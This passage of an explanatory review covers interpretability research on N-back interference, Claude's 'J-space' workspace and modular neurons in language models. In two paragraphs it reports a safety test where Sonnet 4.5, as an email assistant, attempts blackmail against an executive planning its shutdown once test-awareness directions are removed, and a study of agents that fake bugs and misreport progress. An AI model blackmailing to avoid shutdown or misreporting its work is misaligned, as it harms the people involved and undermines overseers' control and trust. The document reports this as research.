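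On 91 to 96% of lure errors, by contrast, a neighbouring item received more attention than the target. Gong argues that the heads attend to earlier copies of the current letter, and on these trials the copy is at the lure. The model needs to use the copy's position to avoid the error. If so, the attention pattern is not evidence for the precision account, although it seems to support it.

The models' activations contained the information needed to tell matches from lures. Gong trained a linear probe on the residual stream to distinguish the two and scored it by how often it ranked a random match above a random lure (0.5 is chance). The models' own preferences scored a median of 0.63 at 2-back and 0.58 at 3-back, while the probe scored 1.00 and 0.98 at the best layer. The probe also correctly classified 95% of the lures that the models had mistaken for matches at 2-back and 86% at 3-back.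 As with the action values that Luo and colleagues studied, the probe could read information that barely affected the models' decisions.

### Sharpening attention and removing distractors

Gong next changed the activations to reduce distracting content. Gong averaged the activations for each of the 20 letters and found the directions that distinguish one letter from another. For each decision, Gong then halved the component along these directions for every earlier letter except the target. This weakened the information about which letters the distractors were but left the information about their positions intact.

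The table gives the median change in d′ across 43 combinations of model and memory load, except for the last row, which covers 14 models at 2-back and 3-back.

| Intervention | Change in d′ |
|---|---|
| Sharpen the three most important heads | +0.05 |
| Replace the ten most important heads' outputs with their averages | −0.93 |
| Do the same to ten random heads | 0.00 |
| Remove half of the distractors' letter information | +0.60 |
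| Remove the same number of random directions | −0.03 |
| Remove the target's letter information | −1.54 |

Removing distractor content improved performance in 42 of the 43 combinations. In the 2-back and 3-back tests, the models mainly became better at rejecting false matches. The median false-alarm rate fell from 23% to 9%, while the median hit rate rose only from 81% to 83%.

Gong offers a simple model of why sharpening does so little. In simplified notation:

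d′ = [S + (1 − α)b] / √[(1 − α)²D + Z]

S is the signal that separates matches from non-matches, and b is the bias from distractors, which is negative when lures make non-matches look like matches. D is the variation that distractors add to the decision, Z is other noise, and α is the fraction of distractor content removed. With invented values of S = 4, b = −1, D = 3 and Z = 1, d′ is 1.5. Removing half the distractor content raises d′ to 2.65. Sharpening a head removes only the distractor content that head lets through. If that is 5% of the total, d′ rises only to 1.58.

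The formula also predicts that removing all the distractor content would work best. In the experiment, removing all of it added 0.46, less than removing half did, so the formula leaves something out.

A more serious problem with using the +0.60 to decide between the accounts is that the code has to know which item is the target in order to spare it, so the intervention does some of the model's selecting. It should help even a model that struggles to locate the target, because a lure with a blurred letter no longer attracts a search for that letter. The failure of sharpening is therefore important evidence. Gong also changed the sharpness of every head at once, and sharper attention was best in only 2 of 30 cases, compared with 19 for flatter attention. When Gong repeated Xiong and colleagues' method, which removes a single direction at the answer positions, the median gain was only 0.11.

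Larger models spread the task over more attention heads. Disabling the ten most important heads lowered d′ by about 1.6 in the smallest Pythia models but by only 0.21 in Qwen2.5-14B. Removing distractor content tended to help larger models more. It raised Qwen2.5-14B's d′ at 3-back from 1.60 to 3.38, above the model's normal 2-back score of 2.42. Interference from distractors therefore persists in larger models, even though the heads responsible for the task are harder to isolate.

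### A limit that training can remove

The transformer design does not impose this limit. Gong trained small transformers from scratch on the N-back task. With one attention layer, d′ fell from 2.67 at 1-back to 2.15 at 6-back. With two layers, a residual stream and learned position codes, d′ stayed between 6.4 and 7.2 at every distance. The first layer can copy the letter from N positions back to the current position, and the second can then compare the two letters without interference from the other letters. Xiong and colleagues also found that a two-layer transformer could learn the task perfectly.

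Recurrent networks can instead be limited by the fixed size of their memory. With a memory of 32 numbers, Gong's LSTM, an older recurrent network, scored 8.2 at 1-back but only 1.8 at 6-back. Enlarging the memory to 512 numbers solved the problem, raising the score to at least 7.9 at every distance. A longer context window would not help a pretrained transformer in the same way, because every letter is already in its context.

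### Near-perfect memory on other tests

Language models score much higher than people on other memory tests. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, gave ten memory tasks to nine models and 50 people. All nine models could repeat 20 digits, while people averaged 6.88. The models also outperformed people on most of the other tasks, including remembering stories and maps. Telling the models to imitate people with limited memories had little consistent effect.

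Wang and colleagues added a store with four slots to make the models forget more like people, based on the theory that people can hold about four chunks of information. The model reads the material, writes short notes in the slots, and answers from the notes alone. With the store, five of the nine models had digit spans of seven to nine, but Claude Opus 4.6 still reached 20 and GPT-5.4 reached 19. The prompt suggested chunks of one to three items, which would allow at most 12 digits, so these two models must have packed more into each slot.

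Even when models scored about as well as people, they forgot differently. With the four-slot store, models often omitted the end of a sequence, which people rarely did. When a model got one digit wrong, it also got the next one wrong 94.1% of the time, compared with 71.2% for people.

These results are compatible with Gong's because the tasks differ in what they require. To repeat a list, a model copies every item in order and has nothing to suppress. In the N-back task, it has to pick out one item from many similar ones by its position. De Langis, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, found a similar contrast between storing and manipulating information. Six models could repeat 50 digits almost perfectly, but their accuracy at reversing 15 digits ranged from 0 to 83%. *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* also reports that 15 frontier models did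 almost perfectly on forward lists, but their accuracy fell sharply on backward ones. However, most of Wang and colleagues' models reversed about 20 digits. Differences in models and prompts may explain the conflicting results.

The N-back scores that Wang and colleagues report vary more than "near ceiling" suggests. GPT-5.4 got 93.1% right and Qwen3-8B with reasoning got 100%, compared with 86.6% for people, but Llama 3.3 70B got 31.5%. One Qwen model scored zero, far below chance, so it probably failed to answer in the required format. The test stopped at 3-back, whereas Gong went up to 6-back and put four lures in every sequence. Gong's models were also smaller and mostly older, and they could not reason in writing before answering.

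Researchers can also add to the memory load by giving a model two tasks at once. In *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, Emura and Sugawara (2026) mixed sums into sentences such as "The cocktail blended the bartender". When GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini had to solve the sums while reading, they were more likely to misread implausible sentences as plausible ones, as people do under load. For four other models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, the sums had a similar effect even when the models could ignore them. In those models, the extra text may have interfered with reading, which would explain the effect without assuming that the two tasks draw on a limited pool of mental effort.

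### A real limit without a separate store

Gong's models do show a human-like limit, and removing distractor content changes their behaviour as the interference account predicts. But the interference arises in how the models read items out of the context. The results do not identify a component that holds a few items, as "working memory" might suggest. Gong also tested only one family of tasks and did not measure what else the important heads do, so there is little evidence on reuse or separability.

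The limit may not be a single capacity. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) reports that models' resistance to old information disrupting the recall of new information correlated only weakly with their resistance to the reverse (r = 0.21). *Unable to Forget* (2025) reports that interference from older information steadily lowered accuracy in models from 0.6 billion to over 600 billion parameters. Cohen and Kincaid (2026), however, suggest in *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* that modern systems can substantially reduce at least one form of interference.

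Agents trained on whole tasks might learn to handle interference better, since training can remove the N-back limit, as it did in the small transformers. An agent that edits its own context could also delete distractors before they interfere. Neither possibility follows from the N-back results, because the models in Gong's study had no such training and could not edit what they read.

A separate internal store would need to hold information that is not written in the context. *Language Models Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory* (2025) tested 17 models for this ability with tasks such as number guessing and found little evidence of it. These behavioural tests could have missed a store that the models did not use for such tasks. The J-space inside Claude, which has a limited capacity like working memory, is a more direct candidate because researchers found it in the model's activations.

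## A shared workspace inside Claude

Researchers at Anthropic found the J-space, a possible internal store in Claude, while testing an idea from neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, the brain consists largely of specialised processors, such as those for vision or movement, that work in parallel and mostly in isolation. A small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace, which broadcasts it to all the processors, so that a person can talk about it, reason with it or use it for a new task. Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux later developed a version in which neurons with long-range connections do the broadcasting and information enters the workspace abruptly, in a step called ignition.

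In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for a counterpart in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated key tests on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Anthropic trained these general chat models partly with reinforcement learning. The researchers also found the workspace in a base model that had not yet had any such training, so reinforcement learning did not create it, although later training changed what it contains.

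### The Jacobian lens

People can usually put into words whatever is in their workspace. Gurnee and colleagues therefore searched the residual stream for directions that make Claude more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. Their method, the Jacobian lens, is named after the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. For every layer ℓ they computed an average:

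J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and text position t, and h_final,t′ is the residual stream at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The fraction measures how a small change in the first shifts the second. E is the average over positions and 1,000 text samples. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by this matrix and apply the model's normal output step:

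lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The function "norm" rescales the vector, W_U gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model output.

Averaging picks out effects that hold in many contexts. In an invented example, one direction raises the score for "spider" by 1 in each of ten contexts, while another raises it by 5 in one context and has no effect in the other nine. The averages are 1 and 0.5, so the first direction counts as more closely linked to the word, even though the second has the largest single effect.

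The logit lens, an older method, leaves out J and applies the output step directly. *J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, compares it with the Jacobian lens on Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" appeared only after layer 26. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first at layers 22 to 24, before "legs" and "claws" replaced it.

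The lens gives every token its own direction at each layer. There are more of these directions than the residual stream has dimensions, so enough of them together could probably describe any activation. The J-space is much narrower, containing only sums of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. The J-space component of an activation is the closest such sum, and it never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activations. The neurons that carry the J-space also carry everything else, so it is not a separate region of the network.

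Researchers can swap two concepts by measuring how strongly an activation contains each word's direction and exchanging the two values. If "spider" has a value of 5 and "ant" has a value of 1, the swap gives "spider" 1 and "ant" 5 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

### Five properties of the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the J-space has five properties that the theory associates with a workspace: report, directed control, internal reasoning, flexible use and selectivity.

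To test whether Claude could report what it was thinking of, the researchers asked it to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked highly in the lens just before the answer, and when they swapped it for "Rugby", Claude said that it had thought of rugby. They then recorded Claude's activations for prompts of the form "Tell me about" followed by a concept, subtracted an average over other concepts, and split the result into a J-space component and a remainder. The J-space component carried only 6 to 7% of the variance. The researchers scaled both parts to the same size and used each one for swaps. Swaps using the J-space component put the new word among the model's five most likely outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. When they also held the J-space readings at their original values, swapping the remainder had no effect.

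The lens partly guarantees this result, because it selects directions for their ability to make the model output words. The other four properties are more surprising.

In a test of directed control, Claude had to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". Neither number appeared in Claude's text. A concept appeared in the lens most often when Claude was told to think about it, less often when Claude was told to ignore it, and almost never when Claude was given no instruction.

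The test of internal reasoning used questions with an unstated middle step, such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Replacing the model's internal direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps produced the intended answer in 54% of trials with Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This is better evidence than the report test because the swapped word never appears in the model's output. The direction for "ant" might have contained some of the answer, "6", but swapping the middle step took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers directly, which suggests that the model used the animal to work out the number.

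Gurnee and colleagues also represented the middle steps with probes built without the lens, then split each probe into a J-space component and a remainder. Swapping the J-space components changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 questions, compared with 28% for the remainders. When the researchers held the relevant J-space readings fixed, the rate for the remainders fell to 6%, so most of their effect had passed through the J-space.

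Planning a rhyme works in a similar way. After "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight" at the start of Claude's second line, which ended in "coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" at every text position changed the ending to "morning light", so the planned word also influenced the word before it. This meets Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for both forward and backward planning, although in only one couplet.

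To test flexible use, the researchers swapped "France" for "China" in several prompts, and Claude gave China's capital, language and continent. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, explains that if Claude kept a separate copy of the country for each type of question, the edit should have changed at most one answer. The wider test used 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. The swap produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 40%, and doubling its strength raised this to 101. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, which were already only weakly present in the lens. Claude may process small numbers outside the J-space or represent them along directions that the lens does not match well.

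Selectivity means that only some tasks depend on the J-space. While Claude read a passage in Spanish, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. Claude then called the language French and, when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The pattern held across eight passages.

A second experiment used text with lines of a regular width. Claude has to track the length of each line to continue such text, but no numbers appeared in the lens while it did so. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared and Claude answered "46". Swapping the forties for the sixties changed the answer to "65" but did not change where Claude broke lines when it continued the text. Claude seems to represent the line length in a form that controls line breaks, and to bring it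 into the J-space only when a question requires it.

### What survives without the J-space

The researchers also suppressed most of the J-space at once. At every text position, they removed the ten strongest word directions across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. In the most severe version, accuracy on the two-step questions fell to nearly zero. Scores barely changed on multiple-choice knowledge questions, judging sentiment or grammar, and finding answers in a passage. Translations, summaries, sonnets and trivia answers became worse than those of an unmodified Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

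Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a division between flexible and automatic processing, but the results don't fit that division exactly. Multiple-choice knowledge questions and trivia questions both depend largely on remembering facts, yet performance held up only on the multiple-choice questions. This may be partly because they require choosing an answer rather than producing one. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict which tasks will depend on the J-space.

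Claude's performance on school mathematics problems dropped much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Writing apparently lets the model keep intermediate results in the text and rely less on the J-space. An agent that reasons in writing might therefore need its J-space less than these short questions suggest.

Some evidence also comes from a safety test in which Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant that could blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before Claude wrote anything. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for such words, the share of runs in which Claude called the situation a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. The contents of the J-space can therefore affect what an agent does, although Claude still did not attempt blackmail in most runs.

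A training experiment on Haiku 4.5 also links the J-space to behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted agent tasks with a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" and trained the model only on its replies. They then gave it transcripts in which an agent had faked a software bug and, without interrupting, asked for a progress report. Training had lowered its dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing 176 word directions related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22. Training the model's replies in one situation had therefore changed its behaviour in another, mostly through word directions in the J-space.

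### How well the theory fits

Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that Claude reproduces the whole architecture of global workspace theory. They found no clearly separate input processors, and the broadcast runs forward through the layers instead of recurrent loops like those in the brain. The lens also finds only concepts named by a single token. "Prompt injection", for example, shows up as "prompt" and "injection". Even a perfect list of words would not show how the concepts relate.

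Anthropic invited outside experts to comment. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) found many similarities to their own theory but also raised objections. While they were writing, Anthropic ran further experiments that addressed some of the objections.

They first objected that nobody had demonstrated ignition. In response, Anthropic blended the input vectors for two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the model's activations changed smoothly with the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way through the network, they stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them. This measurement did not use the Jacobian lens, yet the sharp switching began at about the depth where the lens starts to give meaningful readings. Ignition would be expected to produce this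 switching, but a model that has to settle on one country might also switch sharply without a workspace.

Dehaene and Naccache also thought a capacity of about 25 concepts was high, since most estimates of human working memory are three or four items. Anthropic then tested Claude on long lists of words. When the words were unrelated, the lens showed only about six of those already read at any point, and just one or two at a single layer. When the words came from one category, such as animals, the lens showed nearly the whole category, including words Claude had not yet read. The 25 active word directions may therefore represent only a few ideas. Attention can still retrieve the earlier items, as in the N-back task.

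In another experiment that Dehaene and Naccache inspired, Claude read passages that hinted at a concept, such as France, without naming it. It then had to either name the concept or avoid naming it. Removing the concept's direction from the early workspace layers had little effect when Claude had to name the concept, but made it say the word about five times as often when it had to avoid it. Removing the direction from later layers made Claude less likely to say the word under either instruction. The direction therefore seems to have different functions in earlier and later layers.

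Unlike the brain's workspace, the J-space has no neurons of its own and nothing like recurrent loops to keep its contents active. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that the model's successive layers, and the text it writes and then reads, may partly make up for the missing loops.

Anthropic published their essay with others in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). In this collection, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study the possible moral status of AI systems, separate three claims:

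- Some representations are available for report and reasoning.
- These representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects.
- The stream also connects specialised modules, as global workspace theory requires.

Butlin and colleagues find the evidence for the first claim strong and the evidence for the second suggestive but inconclusive. On the third, they note that Claude may have many overlapping circuits instead of modules. They also warn that the lens picks out directions that affect the output, so it is likely to find influential directions even if each works through a different mechanism.

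Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, so at least some of them are not specific to Claude. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the findings bear on subjective experience.

### Ignoring, relaying or recombining a message

Even a real broadcast might do less than the theory requires, because a component that receives a message could pass on an answer that another component has already computed instead of combining the message with other information. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) presents a test designed to distinguish these cases.

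A small language model with 6.9 million parameters was trained on correct answers, without reinforcement learning. One of its modules reads who holds each object, and another reads where each person is. The modules can exchange information only through a shared workspace. To answer "Where is the football?", the model needs the first module to find who holds the football and the second to find where that person is.

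He and Wu ran the model on two inputs:

| | Who holds the football | Where people are |
|---|---|---|
| Original input | Jeff | Jeff is in the room, Bill is in the hospital |
| Other input | Bill | Bill is in the kitchen |

They then took the first module's message from the other input and inserted it into the run on the original input. The second module still had its own information about where people were, so there were three possible answers:

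- *Room*, if the second module ignores the new message.
- *Kitchen*, if the message contains the final answer from the other input and the second module relays it.
- *Hospital*, if the message contains only "Bill" and the second module looks up his location in its own memory.

Across four trained models, the output was the recombined answer ("hospital" in this example) in 97% of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4% without the inserted message. The message worked by changing what the second module looked up. When He and Wu kept the message but restored the module's original lookup requests, the original output returned in all but one case.

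Similar models did not always recombine. He and Wu trained two models with the same architecture on different data. Both answered almost every question correctly, and both failed without the workspace. A standard patching test also could not distinguish them, because relaying and recombining predict the same answer in that test. The new test showed that one relayed the answer in 511 of 512 cases, while the other recombined in all 512. In a third design, where one module could read all the facts, two models hardly used the workspace. Switching off the broadcast left 2,017 of 2,048 answers correct, and inserting a different broadcast changed none. Building a workspace into a network therefore does not guarantee that the network will learn to use it.

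The test can also detect a workspace whose removal does little damage. He and Wu gave two more models a second route between the modules. These models lost only 22 and 6 of 512 answers when the workspace was switched off, but inserting a message shifted 76 and 134 answers to the recombined one. The second route could replace the workspace, so ablation alone made it seem almost unused.

He and Wu also tried the method on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a pretrained transformer. The model wrote a name and later had to look it up in a table of codes. Inserting the representation of a different name raised the number of recombined answers from 12 to 71 of 128. This shows that the test can work in an ordinary language model. But He and Wu knew where to intervene because the name was written in the text, so the result does not show that Qwen has an internal workspace like the J-space.

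Gurnee and colleagues' swaps provide some evidence against simple relaying in Claude. One edit from "France" to "China" led to different correct answers depending on the question, which a message containing one finished answer could not do. However, the direction for "China" might overlap with those for "Beijing", "Chinese" and "Asia". Researchers could avoid this problem by using made-up facts. They could give Claude two prompts that assign different codes to the same names, move the J-space component for a name from one prompt to the other, and check which code Claude reports. He and Wu suggest applying their method next to workspace-like representations in large models.

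### The Ignition Index

Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, looked for abrupt changes across the layers of 12 open models, including GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma 2. They were general language models, not agents. Rahbar trained probes for linguistic properties at every layer and fitted an S-shaped curve to their accuracy:

accuracy at layer ℓ = low + (high − low) / (1 + e^(−β(ℓ − ℓ₀)))

Here "low" and "high" are the two levels of accuracy, and ℓ₀ is the layer halfway through the rise. The index, β, is larger when the rise is steeper. It averaged 130.0 for standard transformers and 68.7 for Mamba, a type of model without attention. When Rahbar shuffled the probes' labels, the average across the models tested fell from 113.1 to 11.8, so the index depends on real linguistic information.

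The results are weak evidence for ignition. In the brain, ignition is an abrupt response as a stimulus gets stronger, while the index measures an abrupt change from one layer to the next. According to Rahbar's formula, the main part of the rise takes 4.39/β layers, which is about 0.03 layers for the transformers and 0.06 for Mamba. Probes can measure only whole layers, so the data probably can't distinguish these two values. Extreme values also affect the averages, since 23% of the fits reached Rahbar's upper limit of 300.

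Rahbar also predicted that β would rise with model size and input strength, but neither prediction held. Huginn, a recurrent model, was supposed to score highest but averaged 111.0, below the standard transformers. It scored 234.8 when Rahbar instead measured change across repetitions of its loop, but Rahbar chose that measure after seeing the first result. Anthropic's experiment with blended countries is closer to a test of ignition because it varied the input itself.

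### A part, a shared format or a product of the lens

The lens affects some of Gurnee and colleagues' findings. It expresses everything as single words, and it may exaggerate the number of separate concepts and miss content in early layers. But the workspace probably isn't an artifact of the lens. The sharp switch between countries appeared without the lens, and the J-space components of independently built probes accounted for most of those probes' influence on reasoning.

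The model's weights also provide evidence of a shared workspace. In the middle layers, the MLP blocks amplified word directions up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. They also strongly amplified the sparse features most closely aligned with the J-space. In the early workspace layers, they amplified these features even more than the word directions, so the features may match the underlying workspace better than the lens does.

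The J-space does well on readout and predicted change, two of the four tests for a functional part. The evidence for its reuse is the broadest for any candidate found inside a language model so far, even though many individual swaps failed. It is only partly separable, because suppressing it spares many abilities but damages a wide range of others, and doing so requires removing different word directions at each position.

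The workspace is more like a shared format in which many components exchange information than a planner or a controller. The animal in the spider question is written in this format, but other components have to work out what the animal is and how many legs it has. Some attention heads seem to specialise in moving the workspace's contents around. When Gurnee and colleagues disabled the 1% of workspace-layer heads that best fitted this role, Claude reported a concept they had injected 9% of the time, down from 54%. Disabling the same number of random heads did not lower the rate. Disabling the selected heads changed the model's most likely next word at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads.

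"Workspace" describes the J-space better than "working memory" in the sense agent frameworks use. CoALA's working memory persists between calls, whereas the model computes its J-space contents anew at each text position and can retrieve earlier ones only through attention. Gurnee and colleagues do not know what causes a concept to enter the J-space, so they have not found a controller for it. In a long agent task, researchers could swap a concept in the J-space just after the agent runs a search, then count how many later actions follow the new concept before the agent rereads the original in its context.

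## Separate neurons for language and for different kinds of reasoning

The J-space is a format that many of Claude's components share. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked instead for groups of neurons that a model uses for one kind of task and not for others. They took their task categories from neuroscience. In the human brain, largely separate networks handle language, reasoning about other people's minds, and intuitive physics. A fourth network, the multiple-demand network, is active in difficult tasks such as mathematics, logic and reading code.

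The six models came from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families and had 24 to 123 billion parameters. All six were tuned to follow instructions, but the study did not examine agents or isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

### Finding the neurons that matter

The 46 tasks consist of minimal pairs, which are two similar prompts with different correct answers.

| Domain | Tasks | Original prompt | Altered prompt |
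|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | "The keys on the table" → are | "The key on the table" → is |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | "132 − 129 =" → 3 | "130 − 129 =" → 1 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | A hollow rubber duck in the bath → floats | A heavy iron chain in a pool → sinks |
| Social reasoning | 9 | Ali just won the competition → joyful | Ali just lost the competition → sad |

Patching one neuron at a time would show which ones matter, but the 70-billion-parameter Llama model has over two million neurons in its MLP blocks. Han and colleagues used attribution patching, which estimates the effects of all of them at once. Each neuron gets a score:

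score = (activation on original prompt − activation on altered prompt) × gradient

The gradient measures how much the model's preference for the correct answer changes when the neuron's activation changes slightly. In an invented example, a neuron has an activation of 2.0 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and its gradient is 0.4, so it scores 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. Another neuron's activation drops from 3.0 to 0, but its gradient is zero, so it scores zero. The answer does not depend on it, like the search count in the library-catalogue agent.

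For each task, Han and colleagues added up each neuron's scores over all the task's pairs and kept the top 0.1% of neurons, which is 1,311 to 2,523 depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks by dividing the number of neurons in both sets by the number in at least one. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains.

The scores are only estimates, so the researchers also intervened on the neurons directly. While the model did one task, they took the top neurons for a different task and set their activations to what they would have been on the altered version of the current task's prompt. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they did not. All six models showed the same pattern.

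| Domain | Overlap within domain (%) | Overlap with other domains (%) | Points lost on same-domain tasks | Points lost on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9 | 1.0 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2 | 3.1 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7 | 4.7 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

For social reasoning, the difference between the last two columns is not statistically significant (p = 0.074). Formal reasoning strongly influences the averages because it supplies about two thirds of the same-domain pairs. If each domain counted equally, the same-domain loss would be 19.1 points. Some of the formal tasks are also close variants, such as the same kind of sum in digits and in words, so shared neurons are unsurprising.

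The size of the loss also depends on the intervention. Replacing the neurons' activations with those from the altered prompt pushes the model towards a wrong answer, whereas replacing them with average activations only removes information. With averages, the same-domain loss in Qwen2.5-32B fell from 32.9 to 8.0 points for formal reasoning and from 14.9 to 1.8 for physical reasoning. These losses were still larger than those on other domains' tasks, but the model could often answer without the neurons.

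In one example, Han and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-32B how heat ageing affects a rubber band. When they set the top 5% of language neurons to zero, the model's physics was right but its answer had grammatical and spelling errors, such as "entangment". Setting the physical-reasoning neurons to zero instead produced grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions.

### Shared vocabulary and the GPT-2 comparison

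Social tasks mention people and feelings, while physical tasks mention objects and materials, so the neurons might reflect only vocabulary. To check this, Han and colleagues measured the similarity of the prompts in four ways, ranging from counts of shared words to sentence embeddings, which represent a sentence's meaning as a list of numbers. They sorted the tasks into four groups using each measure. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with the four domains, the groups based on neuron overlap scored 0.78 and those based on the best text measure scored 0.39. Tasks in the same domain also tended to have higher neuron overlap after the researchers accounted for text similarity, though the effect was much smaller when they used sentence embeddings.

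These checks cover the prompts but not the answers. Han and colleagues scored neurons only at the last position before the answer, where some neurons may just promote a type of word, such as numbers or emotions. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) provides evidence against this explanation for arithmetic. In models with up to 8 billion parameters, the circuits for sums with answers like "5" were similar to those for sums with answers like "five". The models used a different circuit to write out "2 * 1 + 3" in words than to calculate it. Han and colleagues do not report a similar check for physical and social reasoning.

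They also ran their analysis on GPT-2, an older model with 124 million parameters. GPT-2 did well on the language tasks, but on the reasoning tasks it usually preferred the same answer for both prompts in a pair. Its neurons separated language from everything else but did not clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning, so the tasks and the method do not automatically produce four groups.

However, GPT-2 differs from the other models in size and training, not only in ability. The effect sizes in the supplement are 0.37 for GPT-2 and at least 0.68 for the large models, which don't support the supplement's claim that GPT-2's modularity is an order of magnitude weaker than any large model's. It would be fairer to follow one large model through training and check whether the groups of neurons appear as it learns the tasks.

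### How separate the groups are

An overlap of 12.9% means that even two tasks in the same domain share only about 23% of their top neurons (2 × 0.129 / 1.129 ≈ 0.23). Tasks from different domains share about 6%, still far above the 0.1% expected if the neurons were chosen at random.

The separation is clearest among the most influential neurons. When Han and colleagues kept the top 5% instead of the top 0.1%, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. Changing that many neurons in Qwen2.5-32B lowered scores by 43.0 points on same-domain tasks and 16.6 points on others.

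In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) found less separation when they compared whole circuits in five base models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They made each circuit large enough to recover at least 85% of the model's performance on its task. The median overlap was 15% between two language tasks and 11% between a language task and a task needing reasoning or factual knowledge. Every circuit included all of the model's MLP blocks. Language circuits still performed better on other language tasks than on reasoning or factual tasks. Kisako and colleagues suggest that overlap and performance on other tasks can disagree because a few shared connections may account for much of a circuit's performance, so low overlap does not prove that two circuits are independent.

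Neurons for all four domains lie mostly in the same middle and late layers, although language neurons also appear in early ones. The groups are therefore intermingled, unlike the separate regions of a brain. Each group can still be a functional part, because a part's neurons do not have to be close together. But the groups are modules in a looser sense than the philosopher Jerry Fodor's, since nobody has shown that each one works without information from the others.

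The clustering result is not fully independent of neuroscience, because Han and colleagues chose the four domains first, picked tasks to represent them, and had the algorithm produce exactly four groups. The algorithm could still have grouped the tasks differently, so its agreement with the domains is evidence, but it does not show that four is the natural number of groups. Neuroscientists have not tested many of these tasks in brain scanners, so the match with human brain networks is partly assumed.

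### Mixed evidence for reasoning and social modules

Earlier work found a clear group of units for language but no clear group for reasoning. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) borrowed a method from brain imaging. They compared a model's activations on sentences with its activations on lists of non-words, then zeroed the 1% of units that responded most selectively to sentences. This badly damaged the language abilities of all ten models they tested. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, continued "The quick brown fox" with "of An O of An O of".

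To find reasoning units, they compared hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic. To find social reasoning units, they compared stories about people with false beliefs with stories about misleading photographs or signs. They found specialised reasoning units in only three of ten models and specialised social units in four. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) extended the tests to models with up to 90 billion parameters. Removing the selected units was no more harmful than removing control units, and removing the arithmetic units affected social reasoning more than removing the social units did.

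The method may be part of the reason. Hanna and colleagues note that it can pick units whose activations are always unusually large, and that setting those to zero can damage almost any ability. Attribution patching makes this less likely because it also takes into account a unit's effect on the answer. But social reasoning was the weakest domain in Han and colleagues' study too. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) also reports weaker selectivity for social reasoning than for language or demanding mathematics, in a model trained to develop brain-like regions.

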